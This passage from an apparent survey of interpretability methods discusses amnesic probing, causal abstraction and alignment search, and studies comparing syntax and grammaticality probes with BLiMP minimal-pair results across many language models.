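| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
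| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing the information about them did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. The removal may also have left some nonlinear information about the boundaries in place.

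The result for syntactic relations is weaker than the large drop suggests. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything in the hidden state, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the target words masked, BERT's accuracy was 4.7 per cent after either kind of removal. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses syntactic relations.

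"Amnesic Probing" includes a second control to test whether INLP removed too much. This control gives the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrains its output layer. Accuracy recovered completely for broad parts of speech, but reached only 73.8 per cent for syntactic relations, so the projection must have removed other information too.

After the researchers removed part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on masked words fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent for nouns. It replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. The loss of part-of-speech information explains these changes more easily than general damage would.

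Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. For masked words, removing part-of-speech information harmed the model's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode this information accurately only towards the end of the network. Removing a property therefore does not necessarily matter most at the layer where it is easiest to decode. This complicates the order of layers that Tenney, Das and Pavlick inferred from probes, though they studied a larger version of BERT.

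### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction draws on many properties at once, so Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a test that depends only on number. They took sentences from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's Wikipedia agreement set, masked the verb, and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to its singular and plural forms. They trained separate probes on nouns, visible verbs and masked verbs, and used INLP to remove number at either the subject or the masked verb.

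Removing information about grammatical number from the subject's hidden state reduced BERT's accuracy only in the first eight layers. Removing it from the masked verb's hidden state reduced accuracy only after layer 9. In a sentence like "The boy by the boats is smiling", BERT would therefore have copied the number of "boy" from the subject's hidden state to the verb's by about layer 8, after which it depends on that copy.

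BERT also appears to encode the grammatical number of nouns and verbs in different directions. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers applied the projection for verbs to the subject, and the projection for nouns had little effect at the verb. Lasri and colleagues point out that this answers a possible criticism of amnesic probing, that the projections lower accuracy merely by disturbing hidden states. If that were so, they should also have lowered it somewhat when applied to the wrong word.

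To test how information from the subject reaches the verb, the researchers blocked attention between words. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy by only about 10 points, even over many layers. Blocking attention from every word to the subject reduced it by up to 40 points, with the greatest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

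This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy alone, but it does not settle which grammatical rule BERT follows. The same edit would often harm a model that relies on the first-noun shortcut. Only edits in sentences whose first noun is not the subject could distinguish that shortcut from agreement with the subject. Lasri and colleagues say that they are not testing BERT's knowledge of syntax.

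### When an edit removes the wrong thing

A projection can only be as accurate as the probe that supplies its direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use unrelated features even when the relevant ones alone would give perfect accuracy. This happens because standard training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If an unrelated feature also separates the examples nearest to the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap.

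The two-dimensional example shows the consequences. Suppose that the first number in each hidden state encodes whether the subject is plural (positive) or singular (negative), and the second encodes whether the verb is in the past tense (positive) or the present (negative). The right probe for grammatical number has the weights $(1, 0)$. But plural subjects happened to occur more often with past-tense verbs in the training data, so the probe learned $(2, 1)$. Here are two sentences in the past tense:

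| | Original state | After projection with (1, 0) | After projection with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Singular subject | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The right probe removes grammatical number and leaves tense unchanged, while the slanted probe reverses the tense of the plural sentence. A classifier that uses only the second number in the representation would then label that sentence as present tense. A researcher who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using grammatical number.

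Kumar and colleagues found such damage in experiments on four datasets. The more strongly the unwanted property correlated with the main task, the more information about the task INLP removed, until the classifier could only guess. Even when a classifier had not used the property, INLP either lowered its accuracy or made it start using the property. They concluded that amnesic probing is flawed because a drop in accuracy does not show that the model used the property.

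The control with random directions does not fully address this objection. Random directions are unlikely to match the features the task uses, whereas projecting out a slanted probe's directions systematically removes some of those features. Giving the labels back is a better check, but the retrained layer may compensate for the loss of information that the projection should have left in place. Lasri and colleagues' test with the wrong projection rules out general damage as the explanation, but not every correlated feature of nouns.

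A researcher can reduce the problem before intervening. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the unwanted feature to help separate the examples nearest to the boundary. Training the probe on equal numbers of plural and singular subjects in each tense makes tense much less likely to help in this way, but it cannot rule out features the researcher has not thought of. The researcher can also remove fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe to target information that linear projections miss.

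After a projection, every hidden state has the same value along certain directions, which may never happen when the model processes real text. The later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training, so if the output gets worse, the cause could be the unfamiliar vectors rather than the missing property.

To check whether their edits produced vectors unfamiliar to the model, Giulianelli and colleagues compared perplexity on ordinary sentences with and without the edits, and found no strong differences. The edits also improved agreement, which is hard to attribute to unfamiliar vectors. Causal mediation reduces the risk because it copies a value that the model computed for another input. The combination of values may still be new to the model, since one component has its value for "man" while the others have theirs for "nurse".

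### From removing a property to exchanging it

*Causal abstraction* uses this kind of copying to test a whole hypothesis about how a model solves a task. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm. For agreement, the algorithm might determine the subject's number $N$ and then choose the verb form that matches $N$. If the model implements this algorithm, changing the part of its hidden state that encodes $N$ should have the same effect as changing $N$ in the algorithm.

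The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the model on "The boy by the boats" and replaces only the part that encodes $N$ with the corresponding part from a run on "The boys by the boats". According to the algorithm, the model should now prefer "are". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such exchanges after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

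Finding the right part is difficult because the number may be spread over many positions in the vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the general procedure with an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,\phi(h_{\text{boys}})_N,\ \phi(h_{\text{boy}})_{\text{rest}}\,\big)$$

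The coordinates for $N$ come from the "boys" run and all the others from the "boy" run. The inverse function $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into a hidden state, and the model continues from there. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), researchers train $\phi$ so that the exchanges have the predicted effect. They usually restrict $\phi$ to a linear map, in which case the coordinates for $N$ form a *subspace*, a set of directions in the hidden state. DAS looks for directions that change the output as predicted, unlike INLP, which finds directions that predict a label.

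By 2025, researchers had many methods for locating information in models but few common tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding *circuits*, the components and connections that matter most for a task, and scores them by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other track tests methods for locating causal variables such as $N$. An entrant submits a location in the model and a way of dividing its hidden states into features. The organisers then change the relevant features and measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

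DAS did best on causal variables. *Sparse autoencoders*, which learn without labels to describe each hidden state with a small number of features, did no better than the model's individual neurons. Mueller and colleagues take the differences between methods as a sign of real progress. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, since its training uses the variable that the benchmark tests, while sparse autoencoders are trained without it.

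### A map that fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, one can map any neural network perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different hidden states and that the hidden states can lead to every possible output.

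A sufficiently powerful map can produce this result by solving the task in the network's place. Because each hidden state identifies its input, the map can compute from it any variable the algorithm needs, whether or not the network ever computed that variable. After the exchange, the inverse map can produce a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, although the models could not do the task. In another experiment, a difference between layers that researchers had found with linear maps disappeared with more powerful ones. So a powerful map can mislead researchers about whether a model computes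 something and where.

This is the same dispute as the one over powerful probes, except that the test now includes the model's output. Restricting maps to linear functions avoids the trivial result, but linear maps can miss properties that are encoded nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that models encode some properties this way. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposed judging probes by both accuracy and complexity. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to strike that balance for alignment maps. However, they also found that in the Pythia family of language models, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. Training evidently organises the information in a way that a fixed, unrestricted test would miss.

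*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that methods with nonlinear components did substantially better at locating causal variables. These methods may detect nonlinear information that DAS misses, or their nonlinear components may compute some of the information instead of finding it in the model. Running the same methods on untrained copies of the models, as researchers do with probes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

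## Studies that apply both methods to the same models

Researchers can check whether probes and behavioural tests agree about a model without intervening on it. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019), Alex Warstadt and others used five methods to study how well BERT handled negative polarity items such as "ever". Among other things, they trained a classifier to judge single sentences, compared the sentences of minimal pairs, had BERT fill in a masked word, and probed its sentence vectors for features such as the presence of a word that permits "ever". They found that BERT had learned a good deal about polarity items, but its success varied widely between methods.

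Warstadt's results suggest that the same model and phenomenon can fall into different cells of the four-cell table of probing and behavioural results, depending on the choice of tests. Because the study covered only one model, it could not show whether models that do better on a probe also do better on minimal pairs.

### Thirty-two models and three syntax probes

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared the two methods on 32 models with publicly available weights and up to eight billion parameters. Twenty-one were left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Llama, seven were of the same general type as BERT, and four were versions of T5, which reads its input with one network and writes its output with another.

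They trained three probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, using syntax trees from an automatic parser:

- The structural probe is the one that Hewitt and Manning designed.
- The orthogonal structural probe splits the structural probe's linear map into a rotation and a separate stretching factor for each direction.
- The head-word probe picks out the word on which each word depends, so it recovers the direction of the links as well.

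Before probing, the researchers subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its later hidden states, to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. They chose the layer that gave the best results on the treebank, which was in the first half of the network for most models. They then ran the probes on the acceptable sentence of every BLiMP pair and measured the share of correct links. For each probe, they fitted a straight line in which every model counts as one data point:

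$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \varepsilon$$

A good fit could still be misleading, because a model with generally better hidden states might do better on both measures even if syntax did not link them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that needs no syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, a set of static word vectors. They trained it once on the layers they had chosen for the structural probe and once on those for the head-word probe.

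| Probe | Slope ($\beta_1$) | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that if the structural probe recovers ten percentage points more of the links in one model than in another, the first model's expected BLiMP accuracy is 1.3 points higher. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation. The adjusted $R^2$ estimates how much of the variation between models the probe accounts for, which is about 5 per cent for the structural probe. It can fall slightly below zero when a probe accounts for none of the variation. The only statistically significant predictor in the table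 is a version of the control probe, which has a tiny effect.

### The exception for reflexive pronouns

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of 13 grammatical phenomena, correcting the p-values for the number of tests. They found no significant relation with any of the probes for subject-verb agreement or for *filler-gap dependencies*, which connect a question word to the place where it is understood (as "what" is the object of "find" in "what many waiters find"). One would expect syntax to matter most for these two phenomena. For subject-verb agreement, the slope was slightly negative.

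The exception was *anaphor agreement*, the choice between forms such as "themselves" and "herself". The structural probe predicted it with a slope of 0.165 (corrected $p$ = 0.019, adjusted $R^2$ = 0.268). The orthogonal version predicted it somewhat better, with a slope of 0.173 (corrected $p$ = 0.002, adjusted $R^2$ = 0.364). The head-word probe did not predict it.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this result is spurious. They point out that the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms just as well (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299), although it was not trained on anything grammatical. This shows that an isolated correlation can arise without a syntactic explanation, but it does not explain the correlation for anaphors. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement at all, and when the researchers included both probes in one regression, the structural probe's slope barely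 changed (0.168) and remained significant. The orthogonal probe's result adds little independent support, because its scores closely follow the structural probe's. Testing the same relation on new reflexive sentences would be a better way to settle the matter.

### Matching the probe to the pair

A score for the whole tree counts many links that are irrelevant to the contrast in a minimal pair. In BLiMP's sentence "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model needs to connect "prints" with "aggravate" to choose the plural verb, but it does not need to connect "every" with "vase". Agarwal and colleagues therefore selected four difficult groups of pairs, two with distractors and two with filler-gap dependencies, and identified one *critical edge* in each sentence, the link most relevant to the choice.

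For each sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe recovered this link and whether the model preferred the acceptable version, which places the sentence in one of the four cells. In three of the four groups, the probe result and the model's preference matched in only 40 to 60 per cent of sentences for most models.

That looks like a coin toss, but a match rate also depends on how often the probe and the model succeed. Suppose the probe recovers the link in 50 of 100 sentences and the model passes 90 pairs. The left half of this made-up table shows the strongest relation possible with those totals, and the right half shows no relation:

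| | Strongest relation: passes | Strongest relation: fails | No relation: passes | No relation: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Link recovered** | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| **Link not recovered** | 40 | 10 | 45 | 5 |

The match rate is 60 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Comparing pass rates would show the difference between the cases more clearly. In the first case, the model passes on 100 per cent of the sentences where the probe recovers the link and 80 per cent of those where it doesn't. In the second, it passes on 90 per cent of both groups.

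Another of their tests is closer to that comparison. For each model and each of BLiMP's 67 groups, they checked whether the structural probe recovered more of the tree in sentences from pairs the model passed than in sentences from pairs it failed. Only eight groups had a significant difference in that direction for at least five of the 32 models. This is better evidence of a weak connection than the match rates, although the test again scores the whole tree.

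The critical-edge test also covers only some of the agreement sentences. In "have alarmed", the word that agrees with the subject is "have", but the annotation scheme links the subject to "alarmed". The researchers left out such cases, which reduced the two agreement groups from 1,000 pairs each to 236 and 345.

### How much the missing correlation shows

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntactic probing does not reliably reveal what a model has learned about syntax, and that targeted tests such as BLiMP remain the gold standard. With 32 data points, however, failing to find a relation is not the same as showing that there is none. Their figures for the structural probe imply

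$$R^2 = 1 - (1 - 0.049) \times \frac{30}{31} \approx 0.08,$$

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of this size among 32 models runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. The data are therefore compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation in a sample this small, the true correlation would need to be nearly 0.5.

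Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the models as independent. Four are GPT-2 models of different sizes and four are Pythia models, and models in the same family share much of their design and training text. For the models that are not left-to-right, the researchers also computed BLiMP scores with the substitute that masks each token in turn, which adds differences between models that have nothing to do with syntax.

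A narrow range of scores also makes a correlation harder to find. According to the paper, the head-word probe's line was flat because BLiMP accuracy varied too little for the probe to predict it. If nearly all of the models have learned enough syntax to pass most pairs, the remaining differences in accuracy may come from rare words or the meaning of quantifiers, and even a perfect measure of syntax would not predict those differences.

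The study shows that researchers cannot use these probes to rank current models of this size by their likely BLiMP accuracy. Because it included no interventions, it does not show whether any of the models uses the tree that a probe finds in it.

### Probing for grammaticality itself

A syntax probe predicts a sentence's tree, whereas a minimal pair tests the model's judgement between two sentences. In 2026, two groups removed this difference by training probes to predict whether a sentence is grammatical, so the probe and the model's probabilities can be compared on the same pairs.

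In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a probe without using linguists' test sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. "The boy by the boats is smiling" might become "The boy boats is the by smiling". Some damaged sentences are still grammatical, but when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind, it rated about 94 per cent of the originals and 6 per cent of the damaged copies as grammatical.

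They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. For each of six models, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, they used the layer that worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind, usually one in the middle. On BLiMP, the probes preferred the acceptable sentence in about 80 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 to 80 per cent for the models' own probabilities. The lead ranged from about one point for OLMo 3 to 13 points for the larger Gemma model. It also varied by phenomenon, as these accuracies for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters show, in per cent:

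| Phenomenon | Probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 82 | 94 |
| Polarity items | 68 | 80 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 73 | 83 |
| Islands | 70 | 74 |
| Quantifiers | 75 | 75 |
| Anaphor agreement | 98 | 96 |
| Ellipsis | 86 | 78 |

The subject-verb agreement result is impressive because shuffled words and random insertions have little in common with choosing "is" over "are". For ellipsis (sentences that leave out words the reader can supply) and anaphor agreement, the probabilities did better in all six models.

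The probes had a clearer advantage when Wang and colleagues scored BLiMP's sentences individually instead of in pairs. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79 for the probes and 0.58 to 0.62 for probabilities. The low figures for probabilities fit Hu and colleagues' argument about messages.

A probe that only detected odd sentences should also do well on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. On three such sets, the probes did worse than the probabilities. Their scores on BLiMP sentences also correlated only weakly with the log-probabilities, at 0.23 to 0.31. The probes therefore measure something other than overall likelihood. Adding the log-probability to a probe's input did not consistently improve its performance, which suggests that the hidden state already contained any useful information the log-probability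 provides.

Probes trained only on English also worked in other languages, though unevenly. With the larger Gemma model, AUROC on Swedish sentences was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probabilities. On Chinese minimal pairs, the probe was right 75 per cent of the time and probabilities 62 per cent. But on Dutch minimal pairs, probabilities did better in all four models tested.

### A simpler probe on 25 models

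*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reports a less favourable comparison for probes. It covers 25 left-to-right models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe is a difference of class means, computed from the last token's hidden states in the last layer. The researchers fitted it to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and tested it on BLiMP.

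They first tested the probe on each of BLiMP's 67 groups. They counted it as successful on a group if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the groups for the smallest Pythia model and 94.0 per cent for the largest Qwen3 model.

They then gave the probe the same task as the probabilities, which was to score the acceptable sentence of each pair higher than the other. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of the model's probabilities to 6.9 points above it. The difference correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (0.79), with the probe doing worse mostly in small models and better in some large ones. These figures are averages across phenomena. In nearly every model, the probe was more accurate on some BLiMP groups and the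 probabilities were more accurate on others.

With small models, sentence pairs fall more often into the cell of the table where the model prefers the correct sentence but the probe does not recover the property. These models evidently distinguish many of the sentences somewhere, but not in a way this probe can detect at the last token. With larger models, more pairs fall into the opposite cell, where the hidden states separate the two sentences correctly but the probabilities rank them wrongly. The paper concludes that using only probabilities may underestimate what a model represents.

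To test whether the probe was merely detecting the sentence's probability in the hidden state, the researchers fitted probes to misleading examples, with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should have learned the wrong rule and failed on new sentences, but the largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. Accuracy also fell by an average of only about one point when a probe fitted to plausible sentences was tested on implausible ones.

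### Why the results differ

The three studies use BLiMP and overlapping sets of models, but differ in almost everything else:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe predicts | The syntax tree | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Training data | Newspaper sentences with automatic parses | Ordinary sentences and damaged copies | 1,600 sentences from the linguistics literature |
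| Layer | Best on the treebank | Best on held-out sentences | Last |
| Type of probe | Three linear probes | Linear classifier | Difference of class means |
| Sentence score | Total log-probability, or masked substitute | Log-probability per token | Sentence probability |
| Comparison | Across 32 models | Within each of 6 models | Within each of 25 models |

The choice of layer probably accounts for part of the gap between the two grammaticality probes. In a left-to-right model, the last layer's hidden state at the full stop is used to predict the next token. Whether the finished sentence was grammatical may matter little for that prediction, so a middle layer is a better one to probe. The paper with 25 models scored lower than Wang and colleagues, and it attributes this to not tuning the choice of layer and to using a deliberately simple probe.

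The simpler probe is also at a disadvantage because it cannot learn to ignore irrelevant differences between sentences, as a trained classifier can with enough examples. Wang and colleagues had tens of thousands of examples, while the simpler probe had 1,600. However, the simpler probe's data had an advantage, because examples from linguistics papers are much closer to BLiMP's contrasts than the shuffled newspaper sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

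Part of the lead that Wang and colleagues' probes had on minimal pairs may come from the way sentence probabilities were scored. They divided each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens, which can reverse a correct ranking, though they say that this worked better than using totals. Their six models reached only 75 to 80 per cent on BLiMP, while GPT-2 had reached 81.5 per cent in Warstadt and colleagues' original tests, which used total log-probabilities. The six models have several times as many parameters as GPT-2 and were trained on far more text, so it would be strange if they were worse at the same task. This objection does not apply to the unpaired sentences, since totals would penalise every long sentence.

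These explanations would be fairly easy to separate. Both studies include Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Someone could train both kinds of probe on both sets of sentences at every layer of these models and report the results against both ways of scoring.

The conflict between the grammaticality probes and Agarwal and colleagues' result is smaller than it seems. Probes can be more accurate than probabilities in every model, even if probe accuracy doesn't predict which models' probabilities are most accurate. In Wang and colleagues' results, probes do at least slightly better in all six models, but OLMo 3 has the highest accuracy from probabilities and the lowest from probes, while the larger Gemma model has the highest accuracy from probes and ties for the lowest from probabilities. Six models are too few to establish a negative relation, but the results illustrate that how easily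 a property can be decoded and how well a model's output reflects it can vary separately.

### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

Outside research on grammar, cases where the probe succeeds and the model fails have attracted the most attention, because they suggest that a model has abilities that ordinary tests miss. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that a model can encode the correct answer to a question and still consistently give a wrong one. They also found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others, so it would be a mistake to treat such a probe as a general detector of what a model represents as true.

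McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, found a particularly large gap in a study of literary parallels. The study included 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases that echo each other's structure. For example, one passage says, in translation, that strength might be weakened, health might be wounded and life might die. The task was to rank phrases from a sermon by how closely they paralleled a given phrase from the same sermon.

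The researchers scored the rankings by *mean average precision*. When an item has only one right candidate, its score is one divided by that candidate's rank, so a right candidate ranked third gives a score of 1/3. A small probe trained on the hidden states of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.93. When the researchers asked the same model to rate 20 candidates from 0 to 10, the score was 0.18.

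A score of 0.18 is about what one would get by putting the candidates in random order. With one right phrase among 20, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{20}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{20}\right) \approx 0.18.$$

Some items had more than one right answer, which would raise this figure a little. The model also ranked a right phrase above a wrong one 47 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, so its answers showed no sign of the ability. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did no better, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the same prompts.

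The probe's score is harder to interpret. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and a method that ignored the words and ranked candidates only by their distance from the given phrase scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The hidden states came from the whole sermon, so the probe could have used information about position, but the researchers shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove such cues. The probe may have solved an easier problem than the model did. One could test whether the hidden states encode the parallels themselves by choosing wrong candidates that are as close to the given phrase as the right ones.

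The second task in the study was to recognise stories with the same moral. The researchers used short stories that crowdworkers had written to illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb. The probes and the prompted Llama models all scored about 0.35, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82. McGovern and colleagues take the agreement between the two methods for the Llama models as support for probing. But the prompted Llama models again ranked right and wrong candidates no better than chance, so this is a case where both methods fail. The models may not represent the moral of a story, or the probe may have been too weak and the instructions too difficult.

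In both tasks, the behavioural test was a direct question with a numerical scale. Models often do worse on such questions than their probabilities would suggest, as Hu and Levy found for grammar. A model with one billion parameters may be unable to follow the instructions even if it could distinguish the phrases in another test. Part of the gap between what a model encodes and how it answers is therefore a difference between its results on two kinds of behavioural test, which a researcher can measure without a probe.

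### Recovering hidden states from word associations

Behaviour and hidden states can also agree quite closely if the behavioural task provides enough comparable data. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks from psychology on eight chat models, using a list of 5,000 nouns.

In *free association*, the model receives a word and answers with five others. The researchers repeated this 126 times per word. In *forced choice*, the model receives a word and 16 candidates and picks the two most closely related to it. For each word, the researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 such lists, so that every noun was a candidate for every other noun exactly once. The two tasks provide almost the same number of responses per word, 630 and 626.

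The responses to a word form a row of counts, and two words count as similar if their rows are similar. The researchers reduced the weight of responses that were common for all words, and calculated a behavioural similarity $S^{\text{beh}}_{ij}$ for each pair of nouns $i$ and $j$. They also calculated the similarity $S^{\text{hid}}_{\ell,ij}$ of the two nouns' hidden states at each layer $\ell$. *Representational similarity analysis* then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree:

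$$r_\ell = \text{corr}\big(S^{\text{beh}}_{ij},\; S^{\text{hid}}_{\ell,ij}\big) \quad \text{over pairs } i, j$$

The method needs no probe or labels. It compares only which words are close together and which are far apart, so a row of counts and a hidden state can have different numbers of dimensions.

Forced choice matched the hidden states much better than free association did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the data. For example, a model might respond to "boat" with "water", "sail", "river", "fish" and "captain", and to "ship" with "sea", "cargo", "port", "sailor" and "captain". The two words share only one response, so their rows look quite different, even though the words are close in meaning. Forced choice offers "sailor" and "port" as options for both words, which makes the rows directly comparable.

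The researchers also found that behaviour could predict the hidden-state similarities of words they had left out when fitting the prediction. Forced choice in particular added information beyond static word vectors, BERT and the average of the other models. The average is the most demanding comparison because language models tend to arrange common nouns in similar ways, so any model's associations would partly predict any other model's hidden states. The improvement over the average suggests that the responses also contained information specific to the model that gave them.

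These tasks have no right or wrong answers, so the study fits the four-cell table only loosely, but it is closest to the cell in which both methods succeed. The result is useful for models available only through a service that returns finished text. However, it concerns similarities between common nouns, and choosing the most closely related words is itself a judgment of similarity. Schiekiera and colleagues' method would need a different task to recover how a model represents the subject of a sentence.

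## Questionnaires and checklists for choosing a method

Few researchers have time to apply every method to every question. To help them choose, Belinkov and colleagues opened their 2020 tutorial with a short "Analysis Questionnaire", which they then filled in for several methods.

### The tutorial's questionnaire

The researcher begins with the goal of the study. Some suggested answers describe its purpose: scientific, pedagogical, debugging or debiasing. Others describe whether she wants to understand the model's structure, its decisions or the data. For example, finding out why a model writes "the boy by the boats are" would be debugging aimed at understanding the model's decisions.

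She then states how she will quantify an outcome, for example as the share of sentences with the correct verb. Another researcher could check that number, whereas "a better understanding of agreement" is hard to measure.

Two further questions are about the users or target group. The first is who they are, for example machine-learning experts, subject-matter experts, students or lay users of a system. The second is how much they know about the subject and the model.

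Some of the completed forms also include two follow-up questions about implementation. Does the tool require interaction with the model or the data? And can the user change the model's structure or decisions? These are the tutorial's written answers for probing, challenge sets and an interactive tool for exploring neurons:

| | Probing classifiers | Challenge sets | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
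| **Outcome** | Performance comparisons | (Relative) accuracy across different challenge sets | Hypotheses about the model's behaviour |
| **Knowledge needed** | Enough to understand the model and the problem domain | The target phenomena, but not the model | Enough to understand the metadata |
| **Interaction with model or data** | (not on the form) | None with the inside of the model, which is a "black box" | With data extracted from the model |
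| **Power to change the model** | (not on the form) | No | No |

"Performance comparisons" is a good answer for probing, since a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two answers are missing. Training a probe requires the model's hidden states, and the last answer is no because an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. It becomes yes if the researcher then edits the hidden states.

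The questions about users have a background in visualisation research, where designers have to decide whom a tool is for. In an earlier version of the slides, Belinkov and colleagues cite *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey that sorts visualisation work by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. They remark that this kind of analysis "does not just apply to vis!" For example, an engineer (who) might look for the cause of agreement errors (why) by plotting hidden states (what) on a two-dimensional map (how) after training (when) in a translation system (where).

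Hohman and colleagues distinguish between model developers, model users with some technical background, and non-experts. They also describe the user types that the tutorial adopts: architects, who develop new methods; trainers, who apply a network to a task they know well; and end users, who work with a finished model.

The six questions work well for describing a study, but none of them is about measurement. Belinkov and colleagues improved on them by adding the question about outcomes. However, they left out "when", which matters to a researcher who wants to know when in training a model learns agreement. She would have to run her probe or challenge set on copies of the model saved at different stages.

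### One model, three goals

Suppose a team has trained its own language model and wants to know whether it handles agreement across distractors, as in "The boy by the boats is smiling". The team might fill in the form quite differently depending on why it wants to know:

| | Fix the errors | Make a claim about linguistic knowledge | Locate the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Debugging; model decisions | Scientific; model decisions | Scientific; model structure |
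| **Outcome** | Share of correct verbs with and without distractors, before and after a fix | Share of pairs passed where simple shortcuts fail, compared with people's scores | Change in the preference for "is" over "are" after an edit to a hidden state |
| **Users and their knowledge** | Engineers who know the model | Linguists who know the phenomenon | Researchers who know the model's design in detail |
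| **Access needed** | Outputs | Word probabilities, and hidden states for a probe | Hidden states at every layer |
| **Power to change the model** | Yes, by further training | Not needed | Yes, while the model is running |
| **Method** | Challenge set | Challenge set, with a probe as additional evidence | Intervention, guided by a probe and measured with minimal pairs |

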